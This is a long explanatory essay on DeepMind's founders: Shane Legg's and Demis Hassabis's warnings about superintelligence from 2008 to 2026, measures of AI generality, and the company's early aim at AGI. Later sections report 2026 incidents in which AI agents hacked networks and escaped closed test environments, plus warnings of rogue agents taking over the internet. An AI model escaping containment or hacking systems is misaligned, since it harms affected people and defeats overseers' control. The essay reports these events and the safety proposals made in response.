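Hassabis's warning to Musk is more credible if DeepMind's founders said similar things to people with no money to invest, and Shane Legg was doing so before the company existed. Legg's warnings are the best early evidence of what the founders thought, but they are easy to misattribute to Hassabis, who worked with him and seems to have agreed with much of what he said. Hassabis's own public record on the subject begins in 2015, a year after Google bought DeepMind.

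### Legg's thesis and lecture

Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the University of Lugano, in Switzerland, in June 2008. Most of it is mathematics about idealised agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a machine far more intelligent than people would be far better than them at achieving its goals in almost any circumstances. Near the end of the thesis, Legg (2008) therefore warned that such a machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power". He thought that careful preparation might avert disaster and even bring great prosperity.

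The argument holds even if the machine is not hostile. But it doesn't explain why the machine would harm anyone, because two equally intelligent machines could have opposite goals. Bostrom had given a reason six years earlier in his giant calculator example, where people give a machine the wrong goal by mistake.

According to Mallaby, Legg and Hassabis first bonded at a lecture Legg gave in 2009. It may have been a public talk at Birkbeck College in London on Saturday 31 October. The Lecture List's *Machine super intelligence* advertised that talk as a review of how superintelligent machines might work, and included the question of what had happened to AI's original goal of creating an "intelligent machine". Mallaby could also mean another talk, since both men worked in the same unit at University College London and Legg could have spoken there at any time. Either way, superintelligence was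 the subject that brought them together. It is less clear how much of the lecture was about danger.

### Legg's answers of 2011

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, Legg answered questions by email about the risks of AI for LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the future of AI. The interview's introduction described him as a theorist of superintelligent machines and did not mention DeepMind.

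He called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He was answering a question that assumed nobody did anything to reduce the risks, so he was ranking dangers rather than predicting a disaster. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a later introduction for general readers, quotes this phrase alongside the one about absolute power and credits both to interviews, although the second comes from the thesis.

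The interviewer also asked how likely human extinction was if somebody built AI badly. Legg expected humans to die out eventually, probably in part because of technology. He put the chance of this happening within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

He was more specific about how a disaster might unfold. He thought the people who understood a human-level system would probably scale it up well beyond human ability, and that the machine would then start to improve itself. He didn't know how fast this would happen. He thought it could be very fast, or impossible if each gain in intelligence needed far more computing power than the last. If a superintelligent machine "decided to get rid of us", he thought it would do so efficiently, which was one reason he considered prolonged suffering unlikely. He didn't explain why a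 machine would make that decision. One reader objected that intelligent machines would keep some humans alive because human history would be useful to them, though most people could still die in that case.

Legg thought work on AI risk needed much more funding, but that the bigger obstacle was that few people took human-level AI seriously. When the interviewer asked whether researchers should learn to make AI safe before building it, he called it a "chicken and egg issue". Scientists did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its safety to be "very shaky".

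This view was convenient for someone who had just started a company to build AI. Another reader replied that understanding AI is different from building it, because researchers could study a range of designs, verify that the range was safe, and only then explore within it. Legg's answer looks fairly good in hindsight, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on systems that nobody could have described in 2011. But those systems exist partly because companies like DeepMind went ahead before anyone knew how to make them safe.

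Legg also thought warnings could be dangerous. He believed too few people knew about the risk, but that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

A year later, in Isaacson's account, Hassabis told Musk that superintelligent machines might decide to get rid of people. Legg had already published the same idea, for readers who mostly could not have bought shares in DeepMind. Whether Hassabis took the idea from Legg or the two arrived at it together, Legg's earlier publication makes the story of the 2012 conversation more believable.

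### What Hassabis signed

Hassabis does not appear to have warned the public about AI before DeepMind's sale to Google. The company said little about its work at the time, so his silence is weak evidence about his views. But without a public warning from those years, nobody can compare one with his private warning to Musk.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Jaan Tallinn, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed it. The letter called for research on gaining AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and an attached document listed topics ranging from unemployment and law to keeping control of very capable systems. Musk also signed, and gave $10 million to study the danger. The wording was mild enough that researchers who thought superintelligence far-fetched could sign alongside people who feared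 it, so the three founders' signatures show that they supported work on safety but not how worried they were.

Two years later Hassabis and Musk sat on a panel about superintelligence with Bostrom and Tallinn, at a conference that the institute held at Asilomar in California. The conference produced a list of principles, which Hassabis endorsed. They include cooperation among developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and planning for "catastrophic or existential risks". Their wording was stronger than that of the 2015 letter, but others had again helped to choose it.

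In May 2023, Hassabis and Legg both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It is the most alarming public text with Hassabis's name on it, because it mentions extinction. It gives no cause, and its only remedy is to treat the risk as a global priority, so it could be signed by people who fear terrorists using AI as well as people who fear AI that no human controls.

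In a 2022 episode of DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis suggested that as developers neared AGI, they might pause the push for better performance and study their systems in detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change, and proposed starting with an international body like the United Nations panel of climate scientists.

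### What he said in 2025 and 2026

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis talked mainly about misuse. He expected companies to build powerful agents because they would be useful, and worried about what they could do "in the wrong hands", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He also thought that the more AI development became a race, the harder it would be to keep it safe. His solution was international rules, though he admitted that countries were cooperating less, and he didn't know how to change that. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's joint statement.

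By May 2026, Hassabis had told Google's developer conference that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", a point at which technology changes life beyond recognition. In an interview reported in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said he had picked "a little bit provocative" terms partly because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He described the coming year of AI agents as a "practice run" for AGI and mentioned risks from systems that speed up their own development.

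On 14 July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI carried risks of both misuse and loss of control. He said it was already causing problems for cybersecurity, and that nuclear and biological threats might follow. Further ahead, people would need safeguards to "maintain control" of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that within 18 months the dangerous abilities could be in open-source models, which anyone can download and no government can recall. He also expected risks from the large laboratories' own future models.

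His essay proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, a private watchdog that the financial industry pays for and the US government oversees. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that scores high enough counts as "frontier".
2. Laboratories voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release.
3. Experts test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
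4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that developers needed to slow the pace of their work. He warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed. Hassabis posted his support nine hours after the essay came out. He called the direction "correct for meeting this critical moment" but said the details still needed work. This was not a large change of position for him, since in July he had proposed a mechanism for a slowdown and in 2022 he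 had talked of a pause.

A month later, on 14 October, Hassabis spoke at a summit in Dublin after a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked computer networks or otherwise escaped control. He called the incidents "early warning shots". He said they had not been major because the systems "aren't that powerful yet" (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning*, 2026), but that this could change within a year or two. He wanted a certification process that could adapt as the technology changed and, eventually, an international body. According to La Nación's *Líder de Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían provocar incidentes*, he also said that developers should probably test new models first in isolated environments with no internet connection. Models from other companies had escaped from closed test environments.

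### What changed and what stayed the same

| Date | Audience | Danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Researchers and the public | Unspecified "pitfalls" | Research |
| January 2017 | Conference of invited experts | Superintelligence, existential risk | Cooperation between developers |
| May 2023 | Governments and the public | Extinction, with no cause given | Making it a global priority |
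| February 2025 | Press at the Paris summit | Misuse, made worse by a race | International rules |
| May 2026 | Developers and the press | Poor preparation, self-improving systems | Faster work on safety |
| July 2026 | US government and the public | Misuse and loss of control | Standards body, with power to coordinate a slowdown |
| September 2026 | The public, on X | As in Amodei's essay, chiefly loss of control | Slower development |
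| October 2026 | Summit in Dublin | Loss of control of agents | Isolated testing, certification, an international body |

The danger Hassabis describes has become more concrete and much closer. In 2015 he signed a request for research into unspecified pitfalls, and by late 2026 he was describing a specific kind of accident that might become serious within two years. The remedies he proposes have also become more demanding, probably for the same reason. A 30-day test for models would have made little sense in 2015, when no model needed one.

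Hassabis has wanted developers and countries to cooperate since at least 2017. He has always presented AGI as something worth building, and none of his proposals involves giving it up. Even in the July essay, which provided for a slowdown, he was "confident" that people could deal with the technical risks if they gave themselves enough time.

His public language is also calmer than what he reportedly said in private. In 2012, according to the *New York Times*, he talked about machines destroying humanity on Mars. The essay of July 2026 never mentions extinction, though he wrote it when he thought AGI was only a few years away. He may have become more optimistic, or he may think officials listen better to someone who talks about cybersecurity. The 2023 statement suggests he was still worried about extinction then.

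The evidence of early concern about superintelligence is much better for Legg than for Hassabis. Legg published warnings under his own name in 2008 and 2011, and they are still available. For Hassabis, the only evidence from before 2015 is private conversations that other people described years later. After that, he signed texts written by others, then gave interviews, and finally published his own essay fourteen years after he talked to Musk. It is reasonable to believe that he worried about superintelligence in 2012, since he had chosen to start a company with Legg and the accounts of the conversation agree that he was worried. But nothing he published at the time shows exactly what he feared or how likely he thought it was.

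### Whether the warnings were good for business

A sceptic could say that the warnings also helped DeepMind hire people and raise money. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up with people how soon AGI might arrive, and the risks, to "see how they react to it". He wanted to know whether they were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art, which he considered "an important quality", and this sounds like a way of choosing colleagues. The subject also appealed to some of the few investors who would consider a company with no products. Tallinn has spent much of his own money on reducing the risks of AI, and Musk invested after hearing the warning. According to estropico (2009), who posted a notice of what seems to be the Birkbeck lecture, Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, part of a small movement that took superintelligence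 seriously.

The usual reply is that such warnings were risky for a researcher's career when most researchers found the subject absurd. In the same interview, Legg recalled that many people thought this sort of talk was "completely bonkers". A young scientist who wanted an ordinary academic career had good reason to avoid the subject.

The reply is right about the field as a whole, but Legg often spoke to people who were unusually willing to listen. His thesis supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised the theory of superintelligent agents that the thesis builds on, and LessWrong's readers already worried about AI. The damage to Legg's and Hassabis's reputations also came mostly from saying that AGI was possible at all. Once they had told people they were going to build it, adding that it might be dangerous probably did little further harm and may have made them seem more responsible.

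The timing of the thesis is a better argument for Legg's sincerity. In 2008 he had no company to recruit or raise money for, so DeepMind's needs can't explain why he wrote about disaster. There is no similar evidence for Hassabis, whose earliest known warning was to a man who then gave him money. The case for his sincerity depends more on what he did later, including that he kept returning to the subject for many years after Google's funding had ended his money problems.

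Hassabis's recent warnings raise a different suspicion, that he wants rules that would benefit Google. In September 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written for their own benefit. Hassabis's plan is open to some of the same criticism, because the laboratories would help to design the first tests, and he told Axios that having a model tested would be a "prestige kind of asset". However, start-ups and academics would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier, so the plan seems poorly suited to keeping small competitors out. It would also let an outside body hold back Google's best models. But that body does not exist yet, and Google has not slowed down without one,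 so his support for a slowdown has so far required little of the company.

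## How narrow and general AI are told apart

Legg's thesis defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, a machine that can do only one thing has little intelligence, however well it does it. Legg and his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had already turned the definition into a formula, and Google DeepMind has since published more practical ways to describe how general a system is. Anyone applying them to DeepMind's early work has to decide whether to measure the learning method or the programs it produced, because a general method can produce programs that are all narrow.

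### The universal intelligence measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Almost any task fits this scheme. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money is the reward.

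An agent's universal intelligence is the sum of its expected rewards in all possible environments, with simple environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π (pi) | The agent: a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far |
| μ (mu) | An environment: a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far |
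| E | All the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(μ, π) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity |
| Σ (sigma) | An instruction to add up the results |
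| Υ(π) (upsilon) | The agent's universal intelligence |

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits them and gives 58 next. Under these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average, and Legg and Hutter thought that expecting them was part of being intelligent.

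A toy case with only three environments shows how the sum works.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.25 | 0.525 |

The generalist is mediocre in every environment, including B, but its total is more than twice that of the specialist, which is perfect in B and useless elsewhere. But a generalist that earned only 0.25 in each environment would total about 0.22 and fall behind the specialist. Because the formula combines breadth and skill in one number, a low score could come from a brilliant specialist or a generalist that is bad at everything.

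Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They wrote that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They ranked Deep Blue below a very simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, usually repeats the best one and tries something at random a tenth of the time. That program would be hopeless at chess, but it would learn a little of almost any simple task.

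Deep Blue scores so low partly because chess is complicated. If describing chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits (an invented figure), that environment's weight would have about 300 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Medicine, law and nearly everything else people would want an intelligent machine for would also have tiny weights. Legg and Hutter wondered whether humans might score no higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. Because the measure might rank people below a learning algorithm, it is a poor guide to which machines could outwit people.

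*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 critique of the measure, supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One possible remedy is to count only tasks of "current and future human interest", which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter. The report still uses the original score, but only loosely, to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, with superintelligence well beyond AGI.

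Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can calculate K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest that does a job, you would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those might run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. K also depends slightly on the programming language, so two agents could swap places in the ranking if the language changed. Legg and Hutter expected this to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but they had no elegant way to remove the problem.

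They suggested approximating the score by testing the agent in randomly generated environments and weighting the results. Legg pursued the idea after DeepMind's founding, and in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), he and Veness worked on turning it into a practical test. They thought that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines could not reliably measure their progress.

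### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Twelve years later Legg helped write a much less mathematical scheme in a Google DeepMind paper. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard, and is rated as either narrow or general. The tasks expected of a general system include learning new skills.

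| Level of performance | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
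| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be superintelligence) |

AlphaGo's universal intelligence would be close to zero, because Go is one complicated environment among infinitely many. On the grid, it is narrow and very strong. The grid is better for judging what DeepMind told the public, because it measures strength and breadth separately instead of combining them as the formula does.

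Morris and colleagues acknowledge that their placings are approximate. They put AlphaGo one level below superhuman, perhaps because it lost a game to Lee Sedol, but Genewein and colleagues describe it as superhuman in its single domain. Legg co-wrote both papers. Morris and colleagues also leave open what share of tasks a system must master to be general, but they expect it to be very high and less than 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

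A stronger objection is that generality comes in degrees. A program that plays three board games is a little more general than one that plays a single game, but both belong in the narrow column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, therefore proposed five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, the levels depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of tests and any later revision of the grid remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it, so Google DeepMind would be evaluating its own models.

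### The 2026 cognitive profile

The company's newest way of measuring progress towards AGI avoids the choice between two columns. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March with Legg again among the authors, divide intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. An assessment would have three steps:

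1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, keeping them private so that it cannot have seen the answers in training.
2. A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile with ten percentages. A system might beat the median person in nine faculties but have a very poor memory, and Burnell and colleagues would expect it to fail at some jobs that most people can do. AlphaGo could not attempt most of the tests. The profile compares a system with a general sample of people, while the 2023 grid compares it with people who have the relevant skill. Beating half of a general sample at writing computer programs would be much easier than beating half of all programmers.

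Testers have to decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a model together with any tools built into it, though they admit this is a bit like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. By that standard, a chatbot that can use a chess program would play superb chess even if its language model played badly. Developers could then make a system more general by connecting several narrow programs to a model that selects among them.

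So far the scheme is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build tests. An earlier scheme, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), scored real models against the standard of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but newer models have overtaken both.

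### The hard cases

DeepMind's programs had learned seven Atari games by 2013 and 49 by 2015. A neural network received the pixels on the screen and the score, and learned to predict which joystick movement would earn the most points in the long run. The researchers used the same learning algorithm, network design and settings for every game, but trained a new network for each one, so the network that had learned *Breakout* couldn't play *Pong*.

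To compare scores across games, the researchers used a scale where random play was 0% and a professional games tester was 100%, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains. If random play earned 200 points and the tester 1,200, a program with 950 points would get 75%. The program reached at least 75% in 29 of the 49 games and beat earlier learning methods in 43, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a later summary of the work. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player needs a long run of correct moves to earn any points. A program that starts by trying moves at random therefore has almost nothing to learn from in that game.

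Each trained Atari network was narrow by any of these standards. The training method was much more general, though it still needed a clear score and the chance to play many times, and few tasks outside games offer both.

AlphaGo is easier to classify, because DeepMind built it for Go and trained it partly on games between strong human players. Its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, raises the same difficulty as the Atari programs. Starting with only the rules, it mastered chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself. But DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game. People use the name AlphaZero for both the method, which mastered all three games, and the networks it produced, each of which played only one.

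AlphaFold is narrow in both respects, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins and its designers built a good deal of knowledge about proteins into it. Biologists use its predictions in research on many different diseases, but this doesn't make AlphaFold general, just as a thermometer used in medicine, cooking and engineering still only measures temperature.

Gemini is more general than a system built for one task, because the same model can write an essay, fix a computer program and describe a photograph. Google DeepMind's website lists it separately from the company's "specialized models", which include Veo for video and Lyria for music. Morris and colleagues classed the first Gemini models as emerging AGI in 2023, but that rating is out of date. In 2026 Genewein and colleagues described current AI models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" to be AGI.

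Some of the gaps are in surprisingly easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper from November, tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 simple questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers also arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and checked whether a model could solve a whole group consistently over repeated attempts. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8%. According to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, the best of them reached 92.4% and was not a Google model.

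These results make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the test includes only questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong. They also reflect reliability more than range. A model that usually counts the mugs correctly has the ability to count them, but people can't depend on it. Still, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were on visual tasks, so today's models do have a weak area, which would probably show up as a dip in a cognitive profile. Gemini is better described as a general system with uneven performance than as a narrow one.

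### A general method and a general system

In the toy case, the result can depend heavily on whether one measures the learning method or the networks it produces. Suppose DeepMind trains one method separately in environments A, B and C, and gets three networks. Each network scores 0.6 in its own environment and 0 in the other two.

| What is scored | A | B | C | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
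| Network trained in A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Network trained in B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Network trained in C | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| The method, starting afresh in each | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.525 |

The method scores as well as the generalist, even though it produces only specialists. (The table leaves out the rewards a learner misses while learning.) Legg and Hutter's formula suits methods better than finished products, because their agents learn as they go. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that would get the highest possible score. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so they think it should be compared with a language model's design and training procedure rather than with the trained model.

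In 2015, someone at DeepMind could truthfully have told a worried journalist "our AI is narrow" and a scientist "our method is general". Each existing program played only one game, but the method made it easy for the company to produce more programs. Someone who heard only that the AI was narrow might conclude that DeepMind was building game players and nothing else. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the company saw the games as steps towards AGI.

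A general method does not have to produce a general system. A network trained on one game and then on another tends to lose much of what it learned about the first. So in 2015, researchers who could make a separate program for each of 49 games still didn't know how to make one program that played all 49 well, let alone one that could also read a contract. That narrowness was weak evidence about the programs of 2025, because it was the limitation researchers most wanted to overcome, though it was reasonable to think that doing so might take decades.

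Language models made the difference between method and product less important. Their developers train one network on a wide range of text and pictures, and the model can then do many tasks without separate training for each. Nobody can therefore reassure the public about Gemini by saying that it does only one thing.

### Weakness, tools and human control

A narrow system can be capable, though people often confuse narrowness with weakness and other qualities that can make a system seem harmless. AlphaFold, for example, is narrow but outperforms the best scientists at its task. Generality doesn't guarantee strength either, since Legg and Hutter's simple learner can make some progress at almost anything but is good at very little.

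A tool here means a system that computes or answers on request, while an agent chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Either can be narrow or general, so a system can be a tool without being narrow.

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | AlphaFold, predicting a protein's shape | The Atari programs and AlphaGo, choosing moves to win |
| **General** | Gemini, answering a question | Gemini, carrying out a long task with a web browser |

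DeepMind's best-known early programs were therefore agents, though their actions had no effect outside a game. The bottom row of the table has the same model in both boxes because developers can turn a general tool into an agent without making it any more general. They do this by connecting it to other software and letting it work through a task step by step. They have much less scope to do this with AlphaFold, because its output is a prediction about a protein rather than a plan.

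Whether a system is under human control depends largely on how people use it. Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from performance and generality, on a scale from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI works on its own. In between, the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert. They note that a car able to drive itself anywhere without supervision would probably still be a narrow system, since all it does is drive. A laboratory might also build AGI but not let it act autonomously, for example by having a person approve every action.

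In 2023 Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to become practical only with virtuoso AGI or superintelligence, partly because they assumed that a fully autonomous system would know when to consult people. But by 2026 developers were already giving long tasks to agents that were not yet AGI, and some of those agents caused the break-ins and escapes that Hassabis called early warning shots.

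## The evidence that DeepMind aimed at general AI from the start

In August 2010, about three months before he officially founded DeepMind, Hassabis said in both an interview and a talk that he wanted to build AGI. These statements are the strongest evidence of his aim, because he could not have known then how DeepMind would turn out. The slogan "solve intelligence" and the anecdotes about investors are better known, but they come mostly from later recollections.

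### The interview and talk of August 2010

The Kurzweil Library published the interview on 12 August as *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). The interviewer wrote that in 2005 Hassabis had moved from the "narrow AI" of his video games to the bigger challenge of creating AGI. Hassabis himself said he had taken a doctorate in neuroscience because he thought it would be "crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint" for AGI, and that he planned to put the brain's algorithms into "an AGI system".

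Two days later he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machine intelligence to transform the world. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article for the Economist's magazine *1843*, gives the talk's title as "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Hassabis began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI".

His plan had roughly four steps:

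1. Choose an ability that AI lacks, such as getting from the sight of many streets and buildings to the idea of a city.
2. Find out how the brain does it, using brain scans and recordings from single cells.
3. Work out the algorithm, meaning the procedure that the brain follows.
4. Write a program that does the same job, in whatever way suits a computer.

Hassabis's example in the talk was sleep. He said recent studies showed that the brain replays experiences during sleep and draws general principles from them, and he thought AI researchers should build systems that did something similar. DeepMind's game-playing programs later learned partly by replaying their past experience, a resemblance Hodson points out. So DeepMind seems to have used at least one idea from a talk about AGI in the programs that outsiders saw as game players.

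Hassabis rejected two other routes. One was symbolic AI, in which people write down all the rules a thinking machine needs. It had been popular in the 1980s and 1990s, but he thought the brain's workings were too subtle to describe that way. The other was to copy the brain's physical networks in a computer, as projects at IBM and at a Swiss university were trying to do.

Hassabis had two objections to copying the brain cell by cell. First, the job was too big. He compared it to mapping every star in the universe, and told the Kurzweil Library that AGI by this method was "at least 50 years away". Second, it would produce the wrong kind of knowledge. He compared it to studying a computer's transistors to learn how Microsoft Excel works. Somebody could record what every transistor did and still not realise that the program was adding up a column of figures. His objection to the 50-year timescale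 suggests that he hoped to reach AGI sooner.

Hassabis also put DeepMind's name and logo on the opening slide of his talk about how to build AGI. Hodson believes this was the first public reference to the company. Researchers can describe grand goals in talks and then do something more modest, but the slide connected this goal to DeepMind from its first public mention.

Legg had said similar things earlier. About 50 people attended his Birkbeck lecture on Halloween 2009. Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009) describes the last of its 43 slides, a "vision of the early 2020's" that Legg called the Halloween Scenario. In March 2010 Legg gave a seminar in Oxford to argue that neuroscience offers "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence", according to the abstract in Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial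 intelligence?* (2010). Hassabis told the Singularity Summit something very similar five months later. The two men had evidently agreed on both the goal and the general approach before they had a company.

Hassabis repeated the argument in February 2012, the year he talked to Musk. He was one of several scientists who wrote short pieces about the brain and AI for the journal *Nature*, a century after Alan Turing's birth. He suggested that structures in the brain, such as the cells that animals use for navigation, might inspire new algorithms. He also suggested that if researchers found the brain using an algorithm they already had, they would have more reason to think it could be part of "a general AI system".

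Five years later, Hassabis et al. (2017) cited that piece in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence* and started from the problem of building "human-level general AI". They reasoned that very few of the vast number of possible designs would work, and that the human brain is the only existing proof that any of them can. By then Google had owned DeepMind for three years and AlphaGo had made the company famous, but Hassabis was still making the argument he had made in 2010.

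### The pitch to investors

No copy of DeepMind's original business plan seems to be public. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis described it at Stanford in 2026 as "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else". Hassabis remembered the investors being "quite confused" but said the founders "really meant it". Hodson also reports that "solve intelligence" was the mission statement from the start. The exact words may still be more recent than the plan. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which retells parts of Mallaby's biography, says that Hassabis needed money to "solve intelligence", "as he later put it". He has repeated the line so often that his memory of 2010 is not a reliable guide to when he first used it.

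The investors are better documented than the plan. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded it. Thiel had told the same conference in 2009 that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long to arrive. A second *Book review* of Mallaby's biography gives a different account, in which Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who introduced them both to Thiel. Both accounts could be true, since an invitation to speak would not have guaranteed Hassabis a conversation with Thiel. In either case, the founders looked for money among people who already believed in AGI.

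According to Hodson, Thiel contributed £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million. Blockworks reports that Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company in December 2010, which was about £1.4 million at the exchange rate of the time. That was a very large stake for Hassabis to give up, but Mallaby writes that "there was no other capital available".

Another early backer, David Gammon, would invest only if his family agreed, so Hassabis and Suleyman went to his house and pitched DeepMind to his wife, an artist, and their three sons, the youngest of whom was 14. The family voted unanimously to invest. Hassabis told Mallaby that he could not have started the company without Gammon, but he plainly resented the experience: "I mean, I'm a serious scientist."

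Hassabis had described the goal of building AGI to an interviewer before the summit, and Legg had described it to academics in Oxford who were not investors. Without these statements, the pitch to Thiel would be weak evidence, because founders often tell investors what they want to hear, and Thiel wanted to hear about AGI. AGI was also a poor way to attract most other investors in 2010. One prominent AI researcher told Hassabis that his idea for solving intelligence was "just nonsense". Hassabis had run a games studio and helped to make a bestselling game, so he could probably have raised money more easily for another game.

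The need for money affected how DeepMind presented its research, and not every game it chose was a purely scientific step towards AGI. Atari games were a sensible scientific test, but Mallaby adds that the potential investors had grown up playing them, so a program that mastered *Space Invaders* would be "instantly appealing". By 2013 DeepMind was trying to raise $65 million, with the Atari work as its main selling point. Founders Fund then went back on a promise of $10 million, and DeepMind nearly missed payroll before Hassabis found replacement funding.

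### How Legg talked to recruits

Legg often asked people about AGI and its risks, including in job interviews. According to TIME, he wanted applicants to know what they were getting into. Lila Ibrahim, now DeepMind's chief operating officer, said conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future.

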